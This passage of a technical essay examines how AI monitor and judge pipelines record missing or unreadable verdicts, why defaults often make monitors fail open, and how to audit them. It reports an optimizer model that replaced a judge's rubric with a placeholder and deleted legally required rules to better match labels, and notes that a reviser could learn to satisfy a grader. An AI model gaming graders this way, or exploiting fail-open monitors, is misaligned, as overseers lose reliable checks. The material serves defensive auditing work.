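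If the software always takes the most probable token and sends the same prompt again, it will usually get the same broken answer, so many systems change the prompt. The system in *Bootstrapping Semantic Layer from Execution for Text-to-SQL* (2026), which answers questions by querying databases, adds the type of error and a hint to the conversation and tries up to three times. The formula above doesn't apply exactly to such retries, because the attempts are not independent. A model that can see its first answer may repeat the verdict in valid JSON, which would be ideal, or it may reconsider the verdict.

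Wahi describes a related risk in a system where one model revises prompt changes that a grader model has rejected. The reviser works in one continuing conversation, where it sees the objections to its earlier drafts, so it can learn to satisfy the grader instead of improving the prompt. A monitor that receives only parsing errors has less to learn from, but it could still discover that short answers without quoted commands parse without errors.

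### Whether failures depend on content

The selection effect is only as large as the difference between verdicts in how often the output is valid. There is good evidence that failures are not random, but little evidence on how failure rates differ by verdict.

In *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight judges assess code comments that other models had written in Dutch, English, Greek, Polish and Chinese. Each judge had to return a JSON object that listed any errors and rated the comment as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The researchers tried four kinds of prompt and translated each one, including the JSON field names, into the language of the comments.

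Most judges rarely produced output that the parser rejected, but gpt-oss-20b did so on more than 20% of prompts. LongCat Flash Chat failed unusually often in every language when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen3 VL 235B almost never failed in most conditions, but it often failed in Greek with the same prompt. The failed outputs included malformed JSON, text that repeated until it hit the length limit, and refusals that ignored the schema. Judges also agreed with human experts slightly more with the reasoning prompt than with any other, so a developer who chose a prompt for its accuracy could also have chosen the one most likely to fail.

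Qwen3 VL 235B also returned valid JSON with empty fields. With the reasoning prompt, this happened in more than 60% of its Polish answers and more than 80% of its Dutch ones. An ordinary retry would not start, because the output parses.

The effect of an empty answer depends on the schema. The branch monitor's schema permits only "allow" or "block" as a verdict, so an empty verdict would violate the schema. If a monitor must instead list the rules that an action violates, `{"violations": []}` is a valid answer and means the action is acceptable. A monitor that returned an empty list because it had failed would approve everything. This kind of schema has a built-in default of "allow", which adding a required verdict field would remove.

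Refusals are the failures most likely to depend on the verdict. In *JudgeSense*, one judge declined about a quarter of the items that asked which of two passages better matched a COVID-19 topic, while another judge declined none on identical prompts. Safety filters for biology may explain the difference. Rewording the instruction could also change whether a judge answered. The benchmark records refusals separately from unreadable output, which makes sense because the two call for different responses.

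A monitor is more likely to trigger such a filter when the material it is reviewing is dangerous, which is also when it should block. A refusal is therefore weak evidence for blocking. Software that retries until the filter lets an answer through discards this evidence. If the software instead records the refusal as "allow", the record is the opposite of what the evidence supports.

Filters also stop harmless material. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models invented reports from two sources and asked for the probability that a statement was true. GPT-6 Luna failed to answer 11 of 14,400 prompts, nine because a content filter rejected them and two because the answer was cut short. Three other commercial models had no failures.

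None of these studies compared how often "block" and "allow" answers to the same item were valid, as the formula requires. Enforcing a schema should reduce the problem, but refusals and truncated answers would remain, and these failures may be the most closely tied to content.

### How a default value beat a working judge

Wahi reports a case in which a default value had effects beyond distorting a few records. In an early prototype of the judge that rated code repositories from 1 to 5, a second model, the optimizer, repeatedly rewrote the judge's prompt, and the software kept the version with the smallest mean error.

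In one rewrite, the optimizer replaced the judge's entire scoring rubric with a placeholder, "[...Core Rubrics...]". The judge then returned ordinary prose without any of the expected fields, so the parser failed on every answer. It recorded a 3 for every quality of every piece of code and didn't report the failures.

With the broken prompt, the judge gave no ratings at all. Its mean error was still lower than that of the judge that read the code (0.92 versus 0.96), so the software selected the broken prompt.

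This can happen because the original judge was too generous and a constant 3 was close to the middle of the reference scores. Suppose experts give three repositories 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks them perfectly but scores each one point too high, so its mean error is 1. Recording 3 for all three gives errors of 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. The constant can't show which repository is better, but mean error doesn't measure that. A default in the middle of the scale is hard to beat under this metric, and it is also attractive because it seems neutral.

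Wahi describes the cause as an error-handling branch "nobody thought of as part of the metric". Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the mistake, but also counts it among the changes that automatic checks rejected. Wahi's later system checks that each new prompt still asks for the same output format before using it.

The opposite error also occurred when another rewrite changed the requested output from a single JSON object to a list of findings. The agent returned a list with correct classifications, but the scoring script could only work with an object and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding software handled the crash, the run either stopped or recorded a pass rate of 0%, which caused the system to discard a good prompt.

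In a third case, a program turned human contract reviewers' comments into reference labels, and it labelled a clause acceptable whenever a particular piece of text was missing from the record. One agreement received this label by default, although it lacked tax clauses that the law required. When an agent correctly pointed out the missing clauses, the judge followed the label and marked the agent wrong. The optimizer then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt because this made the agent's answers match the labels better.

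In all three cases, the damage spread because another program acted on the recorded values. If a person had read the first judge's answers, the missing ratings would have been obvious.

### Which way each default pushes the results

Published pipelines use very different defaults, and each one moves the results in its own direction.

Some pipelines record the lowest possible value when they can't get a readable answer from the model. *Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of ranking search results with models, which either scored each document separately or sorted a list of documents. The software retried a failed call up to three times, then gave the document a relevance score of zero or, when sorting, put it in last place. A relevant document with an unreadable score therefore ranked at the bottom. Invalid output was more common when the models sorted lists,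 so this default put sorting at a disadvantage in the comparison. The disadvantage was probably negligible for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, since schema enforcement cut such errors to effectively zero, but schema enforcement wasn't available for the other two models at the time.

Some systems replace a failed answer with the last valid one. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (Hirota, Kanna and colleagues, 2026) studied panels of 50 model-based agents that repeatedly estimated a time of day after seeing some of the other agents' estimates. If an agent still failed after retries, the software reused its previous estimate and marked it as a substitute. This makes agents look more settled than they are. It also affects agents that answered normally, because they receive the old estimate as if it were new. In one trial, 37.87% of the answers were substitutes. The researchers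 excluded an agent's substituted answers from its own averages, but including them changed none of the main classifications.

Shao and colleagues replaced each missing answer with the prior, the probability before any evidence. This biases the results toward finding that a model ignored the evidence. It can also give a model credit for an answer it never gave, because in some of their test cases the prior was exactly what the rule under study prescribed. There were so few failures that dropping every incomplete case only moved their main estimate from 0.259 to 0.258.

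All three defaults would usually make a monitor allow the action. The lowest risk score is zero. The previous verdict is nearly always "allow", and it concerned a different action. If 1% of actions are violations, the prior probability of a violation is 1%, far below any sensible cutoff for blocking. A developer could choose any of these defaults as a neutral value and end up with a monitor that fails open.

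*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* takes the opposite approach. If its software can't recover the judge's label, it records "unknown" and counts the tested model's response as a safety failure. This can raise the measured failure rate by counting the judge's formatting errors against the tested model. The rule is cautious for a safety test but poor for comparing models, because a model would look more dangerous if its responses made the judge's labels harder to recover. The rule didn't affect this study's results because the software never had to apply it.

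Excluding unreadable answers tilts the results toward cases the judge can answer easily. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) excluded them when testing whether irrelevant cues, such as a claim that GPT-4 wrote an answer, change a judge's score. They expected the exclusions not to bias the results because each judge lost less than 3% of its scores, at similar rates in every condition. The low rate is more reassuring than the similarity across conditions, because a judge could lose mostly low scores in one condition and mostly high scores in another at the same rate.

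*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested whether judges change their verdicts when someone rewrites the safety policy. One judge's flip rate rose from 7.6% to 26.6% when all unreadable verdicts were counted as flips instead of being excluded. The other three judges had no unreadable verdicts, so their rates stayed the same.

How unreadable judgments are counted matters less when they are rare or when a judge errs about as often in either direction. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) collected 52,500 judgments from seven models, and 94.2% were readable. Counting the rest as positive, counting them as negative or dropping them changed a model's error rate by at most 6.1 percentage points, and by less than 2 points for five of the seven. For the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, 23% of judgments were unreadable. The analysis required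 at least three readable judgments per item, and in one condition Gemma 3 1B met that requirement on only 79 of 150 items from one benchmark and 52 of 100 from another, so its results there cover only about half of the items.

### Failing open and failing closed

When a model returns no usable judgment, a researcher can exclude the item, but a monitor's software has to either let the action run or stop it. Letting it run (failing open) keeps work moving when the monitor breaks, while stopping it (failing closed) keeps unreviewed actions from running.

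Failing open is common. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 496 places where 40 popular open-source agent systems call a language model. They had AI agents work out, without seeing the code, what each call needed to guarantee, and then compared this with what the code enforced. Human reviewers checked each step. In 44% of the conflicts between the code and the task's requirements, the code failed open.

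Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional component that uses a model to check whether an action complies with a policy. The component returns "allow" if the model's reply is empty, if the software can't parse it, or if the request fails. The check can end in six ways, and five of them allow the action. By contrast, the early Codex reviewer denied actions after any such error.

Google's choice is defensible when a sandbox or a user's approval also stands in the way, because a broken monitor that fails open then leaves the system about as safe as it was without the monitor. This no longer holds once people rely on the monitor and remove the other safeguards. Weng and colleagues also found that 48% of the models' outputs determined what the program did next or were executed, and that 73% of those never reached a person.

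Software can also fail open when the monitor works correctly. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (2026) describes a safety check that flagged a harmful test output, but the software allowed the output because nobody had connected the check's result to the decision to block. After developers connected them, the software blocked the same test. It had defaulted to "allow" because it blocked outputs only when instructed to.

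Which policy is better depends on the costs. Let $p$ be the probability that an action with no valid verdict is dangerous, $M$ the cost of letting a dangerous action run, and $F$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. Failing closed is cheaper on average when

$$pM > (1-p)F, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{M}{F} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If 1% of these actions are dangerous, failing closed is justified only when a miss does more than 99 times as much harm as a false block. Deleting colleagues' work could easily be that harmful, but an unnecessary run of a test suite would not be. If 10% are dangerous, the threshold drops to 9 times. Anything that makes "block" answers harder to read therefore strengthens the case for failing closed, provided the monitor's verdicts are reasonably accurate.

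When real blocks are rare, even a few false ones can make up a large share of the total. The illustrative Codex example has 7 denials in 720 actions. If another 1% of the actions produced no valid verdict, failing closed would add about seven denials, and about half of all denials would then come from broken output. *Countermind* (2025), a proposed security design that fails closed by default, warns that false blocks frustrate legitimate users and make an application less useful. Those users might turn the monitor off, which would reduce safety more than an occasional missed verdict would.

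Failures also tend to happen in clusters. During an outage, a system that fails closed stops all work, and one that fails open runs everything without review. The same average failure rate of 0.1% could come from isolated failures, one in every thousand actions, or from an entire afternoon without a monitor.

A false block may not be final, because the agent can submit the same command again and give the monitor a new set of attempts. In the earlier example, three attempts with a default of "block" stopped the command 46% of the time. If the agent submitted it twice and the results were independent, both submissions would be blocked only 21% of the time. The software can prevent this by recording that it has already blocked the command, but then a block caused by a formatting error becomes permanent.

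Some systems avoid the choice by handling each kind of failure differently. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026), models propose settings for a simulated chemical plant. If the connection fails, the software immediately stops the loop and marks the cycle as failed, without retrying or switching to another model. If it can't parse an answer, it sends back details of the error and asks for a revision. When the allowed revisions run out, it logs the case as "escalate", or stops with an error if it has not yet accepted any setting. The log therefore distinguishes a lost connection from an unreadable answer, and neither looks like a judgment. But escalation helps only if someone responds and reads the request carefully.

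Blocking a command can be dangerous, since a robot that is already pressing on something may do more harm if the software rejects its next command. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a system that checks commands to robots controlled by language models, therefore fails closed for ordinary tasks but approves a few emergency actions in advance. The robot may always stop moving, release dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask a person for help. For a coding agent, the equivalent might be permission to save its work and undo an unfinished change. Every ordinary command must also pass through the checking component, so a crash there can't let an unchecked command reach the motors.

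## How to audit a verdict pipeline

Ideally, an audit would compare each recorded verdict with the monitor's actual conclusion, but no direct record of that conclusion exists, because the prompt, the format and chance influence any text the model writes. Auditors therefore have to use imperfect substitutes.

### What to compare a verdict with

Human labels show whether a recorded verdict is right, but not whether it matches what the judge decided. Suppose the branch monitor wrongly concludes that the delete command is acceptable, and a faulty parser records "block". The recorded verdict matches the human label even though the pipeline reversed the monitor's judgment. Labels can also differ from a judge's verdicts because the annotators understood the task differently. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used a judge to score simulated witnesses in legal cases. To avoid this problem, it gave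 its human annotators the judge's definitions. It also hid the judge's scores from them.

A free-form answer shows what the model writes without a required format, but a person or another model still has to turn it into a verdict. A model doing this may apply its own standard, as one did in Cichoń and Dmitruk's tests. A difference between formats also doesn't prove that the required format made the answers worse, because free-form answers aren't always better. GPT-5.4 nano, for example, solved more logic puzzles when the prompt asked for JSON.

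Repeated sampling shows how stable a model's verdict is. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, judges received identical requests with random sampling turned off, yet two runs gave different verdicts on 0.13% to 9.7% of items, depending on the judge. On the items where the main judge's verdict ever changed, runs disagreed about 40% of the time. But every sample passes through the same format, so ten identical "allow" verdicts could all result from the same token mask.

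Comparing label probabilities avoids the parser, but the most probable label may not match what the model would write. Berriche and colleagues tested both methods on one cybersecurity benchmark. Gemma 4 scored 45.7% when software extracted its answers from generated text and 86.6% when the software compared the options' probabilities. Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% with extraction and 59.2% with probabilities.

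Researchers can also examine the internal activations of an open model. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a guard model's activations to test whether the guard had detected the harmful content in disguised prompts. The method appeared to work for 17 of 19 kinds of disguise under an ordinary significance test, but for only 6 after they controlled for the difference in length between harmful and harmless prompts. Internal activations are therefore not yet a reliable record of a model's judgment either.

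A practical audit uses a different reference for each step. It checks parsing and repair against the stored text, where a person can read what the monitor wrote. It checks the effect of the format by comparing the verdict with the same model's verdict on the same item in another format. It checks whether the final verdict is right by comparing it with human labels.

### Keep every attempt

The software should store the full prompt, every raw output and every error message, including those from attempts that it later replaces, because an audit depends on this text and many pipelines discard it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to keep the judge's logs as well as those of the model under test. It also asks for the model version,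 the provider, the exact version of the code, the prompt templates and the scoring settings.

Auditors should take a pipeline's settings from the running code. Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark whose paper specified random sampling, but whose released script in effect always chose the most probable token. For one model, switching between the two changed the correctness of 274 out of 500 answers.

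Each recorded verdict also needs a label for how the software obtained it: first-pass, retried, repaired or default. A verdict that was both retried and repaired can be labeled repaired, as long as the log records both steps. Xie and colleagues kept the records of first attempts and linked them to a second set that included retries, which makes it possible to calculate results with or without the retries.

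If the parser has several fallbacks, the log should record which one produced each verdict. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, tries six rules in order from most to least trusted. The first looks for a verdict inside a box, and the sixth takes the last "correct" or "incorrect" anywhere in the text. The last three rules supplied most of the verdicts when judges had only 10 tokens for their answers, but the first rule supplied most of them when judges had 8,192. Two runs can therefore have the same parse rate even if the verdicts from one are much less reliable.

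Missing verdicts need their own values, such as "refused" or "malformed". *JudgeSense* excludes refusals from its score for consistency across reworded prompts. If a refusal counted as an ordinary label, a judge that refused every item would look perfectly consistent.

### Replay the stored text

An auditor can test the pipeline without new model calls by running the stored outputs through a strict parser that accepts only a complete, valid object with a permitted verdict and makes no repairs. If the strict parser and the working parser return different verdicts for the same text, at least one of them has a bug. If only the working parser returns a verdict, a person should read the output without seeing the recorded verdict. For retried items, the person should also read the discarded attempts to check whether the retry changed the verdict.

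Berriche and colleagues call this re-scoring, and they call having the model answer again re-generation. Re-scoring keeps the text the same, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the parser.

The strict parser has to check that each required field is not empty, because the judges that Katzy and colleagues tested sometimes returned valid but empty JSON. The pipeline in *Reading Between The Lines* had no separate check for missing fields, but the paper sets a good example by reporting that the pipeline neither retried malformed judge outputs nor filled in missing values.

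Unreadable outputs must also stay in the denominator. On one task in Berriche and colleagues' audit, Gemma 4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions. Both were correct, so the benchmark's own method scored the model at 100.0%. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives 0.2%.

### Run the same items in different formats

Replaying old text can't show what the monitor would have written in another format. For that, the auditor needs new runs on the same items:

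1. free-form answers, with no format request
2. the format request, with nothing enforcing it
3. the format request with constrained decoding
4. an exact repeat of whichever condition the working monitor uses

The first three runs follow the design of *The Format Tax*, and the fourth measures how many verdicts change by chance. A run with constrained decoding but no format request would complete the set, but this is impossible on services such as Anthropic's, which add their own format instructions.

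Everything else should stay the same, including the policy, the names and order of the labels, the token limit and the room for reasoning before the verdict.

If the service answers an identical request from its cache, the repeat run will make the monitor look more stable than it is. *Pinned and Still Unstable* suggests making each prompt unique by adding a short string that doesn't change the prompt's meaning.

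A random sample of a monitor's traffic would consist mostly of harmless actions with obvious verdicts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) advises oversampling rare but important categories, cases near a threshold, and runs that hit a token limit. The flip rate in such a sample will probably be higher than in ordinary traffic, so the auditor must weight each group by its share of ordinary traffic to estimate how often the working monitor is affected.

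### Count the flips in each direction

Because equal block rates can hide many flips, the audit should count the flips in each direction separately:

| | Formatted answer: block | Formatted answer: allow |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form answer: block | both block | $b$ lost blocks |
| Free-form answer: allow | $c$ new blocks | both allow |

With $N$ items, the format changes the block rate by $(c-b)/N$. McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether chance could explain the difference between $b$ and $c$. If the format had no effect on the block rate, a flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least this uneven:

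$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{b+c}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, $p$ is 1. Items on which the formats agree don't enter the calculation. When human labels are available, the same test works with "right" and "wrong" in place of "block" and "allow".

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with 20 problems. A new method corrects eight of an old method's errors and introduces one, and the two agree on the other 11. If the methods were equally accurate, each of the nine disagreements would be like a coin toss. Nine tosses have 512 possible outcomes, of which one has no heads and nine have exactly one, so the two-sided $p$ is 2 × 10/512, or about 0.04.

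Many programs use an approximation based on $(b-c)^2/(b+c)$, which is less accurate when there are few flips. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) switches to the exact formula below 25 flips, but a computer can easily use the exact formula every time.

Comparing the two block rates as if they came from different items would make the test much weaker. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (*When LLMs get significantly worse*, 2026) used McNemar's test for paired data to detect whether a more efficient way of running a model had made it less accurate. For a model with 50% accuracy and a flip rate of 10%, they calculate that ignoring the pairing would overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2.

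Their approximation also gives the number of items an audit needs. Let $f$ be the share of items that flip and $\delta$ the drop in the block rate that the auditor wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a one-sided test at the 5% level,

$$N \approx \frac{6.2\,f}{\delta^2}$$

If 2% of verdicts flip and the block rate falls by half a percentage point, the audit needs about 5,000 items to detect the drop. A one-sided test can detect only a drop in the block rate, so the auditor has to choose it before seeing the results.

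McNemar's test detects only a net shift. If a format turned 50 blocks into approvals and 50 approvals into blocks, $p$ would be 1 even though 100 verdicts had changed. To check whether a format changes more verdicts than ordinary noise does, an auditor can compare the monitor's original run with an exact repeat and with a run in another format. The auditor counts the items on which only the other format disagrees with the original, and the items on which only the repeat does. If the format adds nothing to the noise, the two counts should be about equal, and McNemar's test can compare them too.

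Small samples can produce convincing patterns that aren't real. In a pilot by Aamir and Bin Adil, a model dropped its answer without giving another in 5 of 24 conversations where the user appealed to other people's opinions, and in none of 72 others. Chance alone should produce this less than once in 1,000 times, but the pattern disappeared when they collected four times as much data. An auditor who finds flips concentrated in one kind of case should check the pattern on new items.

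### Plant cases with known answers

If a monitor rarely blocks anything, an auditor can learn little from ordinary items about whether the pipeline loses blocks. The auditor can instead plant transcripts with an obvious verdict, such as one where an agent deletes a customer database after the user told it not to, and send them through the whole pipeline.

Malformed outputs don't need a model at all. The auditor can write them by hand, decide on the correct result for each and feed them straight to the parser:

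| Planted output | Correct result |
|---|---|
| A valid "block" object inside a code fence | block |
| An "allow" object marked as a draft, then a final "block" object | block, or no verdict |
| A risk score that may have lost its last digit | no verdict |
| "disallow" where the schema permits only "allow" and "block" | no verdict |
| An object whose verdict field is empty | no verdict |
| An error message that contains the word "allowed" | no verdict |

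The test should continue past the parser to confirm that a missing verdict triggers the intended default and that a "block" verdict actually stops the command. Such a test would have exposed the unconnected safety check described in *Monitor-Validity Failures*.

If all $n$ planted blocks reach the record intact, the auditor can be 95% confident that the pipeline loses fewer than about $3/n$ of such blocks. With 300 planted blocks, that limit is 1%. The limit applies only to blocks like the planted ones, so some of the planted blocks should contain the long quoted commands that tend to break JSON.

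### Look for results that cannot be right

Some faults are visible in the totals. Aamir and Bin Adil, who found their parser bug this way, recommend checking for outcomes that should occur but never do, and for accuracy too high for the model. In Wahi's prototype, an unbroken column of 3s would have revealed the silent parser failure. For a monitor, the warning signs include a day with no blocks and a block rate that changes suddenly after a software update.

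Software that reads label probabilities should also record their sum, which Zhang and colleagues use to detect readings taken at the wrong position. They also found that a label's token has to include any space before the label. Software that looks up "block" without the space may read the probability of a different token.

The auditor should sort failures by type as well as count them, because different types need different fixes. Xu and colleagues found four main types among their judges' unreadable scores: words such as "high" instead of a number, numbers outside the scale, ranges such as "7–8", and answers cut off before the score. Scores in words and cut-off answers made up more than half of every judge's failures. A higher token limit would help with cut-off answers but not with a judge that writes "high".

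### Set a limit that stops the run

*Pinned and Still Unstable* tested each judge's output format before a large run and checked the parse-error rate after every repetition. The experiment would stop if the rate exceeded 1% in the first repetition or 0.5% in a later one.

A 1% limit on unreadable verdicts may be too loose for a monitor. If the monitor's recorded flags make up 2% of all items and another 1% of verdicts are unreadable, the unreadable verdicts could contain a third of all its flags. With a 0.1% limit, that share would be at most about 5%. The limit should therefore be far below the flag rate. The software should apply it to recent items rather than the whole history, because months of normal operation would hide an afternoon's outage.

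The developer of a live monitor has to decide beforehand what happens when the monitor reaches the limit. For example, approvals could go to a person or a backup monitor. The limit applies only to errors that the software detects, so it would not have stopped Wahi's judge.

### An example with 10,000 items

Suppose a monitor reviews 10,000 actions, and the software records "allow" when it can't obtain a verdict. The log shows how it obtained each one:

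| Source of the recorded verdict | Items | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First-pass | 9,600 | 192 |
| Retried | 250 | 10 |
| Repaired | 100 | 4 |
| Default ("allow") | 50 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 206 |

The recorded flag rate is 206/10,000, or 2.06%. But the 50 defaults aren't judgments, and the monitor might have flagged none of those actions or all of them. In general, if $F$ of the trusted verdicts are flags and $U$ verdicts are unknown, then

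$$\frac{F}{N} \le \text{flag rate} \le \frac{F+U}{N}$$

If only the defaults are unknown, $F$ is 206 and $U$ is 50, so the rate lies between 2.06% and 2.56%. At the upper end, the software would have let through 50 of the 256 actions that the monitor judged should be flagged, or about a fifth.

An auditor who trusts only the first pass would keep its 192 flags and treat the 400 verdicts that failed to parse on that pass as unknown. The flag rate then lies between 1.92% and 5.92%. The upper limit is nearly three times the recorded rate, even though 96% of the verdicts parsed on the first attempt.

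The extremes are unlikely. The monitor flagged 4% of the retried and repaired items. If it had flagged the same share of the defaults, the overall rate would be 2.08%. That 4% is twice the first-pass rate, which suggests that violations are more common among items with formatting problems, so the auditor shouldn't assume that the defaults resemble ordinary items.

Reading the 50 defaulted outputs would narrow the range. Suppose 30 clearly conclude that the action is acceptable, 8 conclude that it should be flagged, and 12 stop before reaching a conclusion. The known flags would then rise to 214 and the unknown verdicts would fall to 12, so the rate would lie between 2.14% and 2.26%.

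These bounds cover only the uncertainty from missing or doubtful verdicts. If the 10,000 actions are a sample from a larger set, sampling error adds about 0.3 percentage points in either direction. The bounds also count the first-pass verdicts as recorded, even though the format may have changed some of them.

### Guidance on logging and reporting

Official guidance covers logging in more detail than missing verdicts. The International Network advises evaluators to start with small runs, label each run's purpose, read transcripts for formatting errors and compare a judge's outputs with human judgments on a representative sample. Its guidance sets no limit on parse errors and no rule for counting a judge's unreadable verdicts. It mainly covers tests of what models can do, and other documents cover evaluations of agents.

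The Network's guidance builds on a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft is voluntary and covers how to run and report benchmarks, but not how to operate a live monitor.

Dubois and colleagues warn that keyword searches of logs miss many refusals because models word them in different ways. In their worked example, they remove incomplete runs before analyzing the logs. That suits their question, but an audit of a verdict pipeline should keep those runs because they are the most likely to have received a default verdict. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that developers should normally release their evaluation logs, restricting access where necessary.

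Some papers follow more specific rules for reporting failures. *PRIMEAPE* reports how often a judge followed the format separately from how often the parser found a valid verdict, so a judge with untidy but readable answers isn't mistaken for one that gives no valid verdict. *JudgeSense* gives the number of items behind every score. When some judges refuse items, it also compares the judges on only the items they all answered, and reports a figure that counts every refusal as a disagreement.

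*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether judges notice that a cited document is out of date. It counts an unreadable reply as a missed fault when the answer under review has a fault, and as a false alarm when the answer is correct. This gives a lower limit on the judge's performance, but the report should include how many of the errors were unreadable replies.

To measure noise, *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends running each judge at least five times and reporting a confidence interval for the flip rate. Few evaluations publish enough detail for others to repeat them. Berriche and colleagues audited eight benchmarks and found that 44 of 72 pipeline settings could not be reproduced from the documentation alone.

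### Costs and blind spots

Replaying stored text costs almost nothing. The new runs are more expensive because testing 5,000 items under four conditions takes 20,000 calls to the monitor. The two pilots for *Pinned and Still Unstable* cost about $33 for roughly 3,700 judgments. At that price, 20,000 calls would cost about $180, though long agent transcripts would cost more. At a minute each, a person would need almost seven hours to review the 400 doubtful outputs in the example. Storing a monitor's prompts is also risky because they can contain passwords and private code.

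If the service returns only the final text, an audit can't recover what the mask removed, such as a preference for "escalate". The free-form run may reveal such a preference, but it is a new query with a different prompt.

Comparing formats also misses errors that occur in all of them. A monitor that always mistakes a force-push for a harmless command will give the same wrong verdict in every format, and only human labels or planted cases can expose the mistake. None of these tests can show whether a written rationale led to the verdict.

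The results apply only to the model, prompt, schema and parser that the auditor tested. A provider can change how it runs the model even when the developer changes nothing, so the planted cases should run on a schedule as well as after every update.
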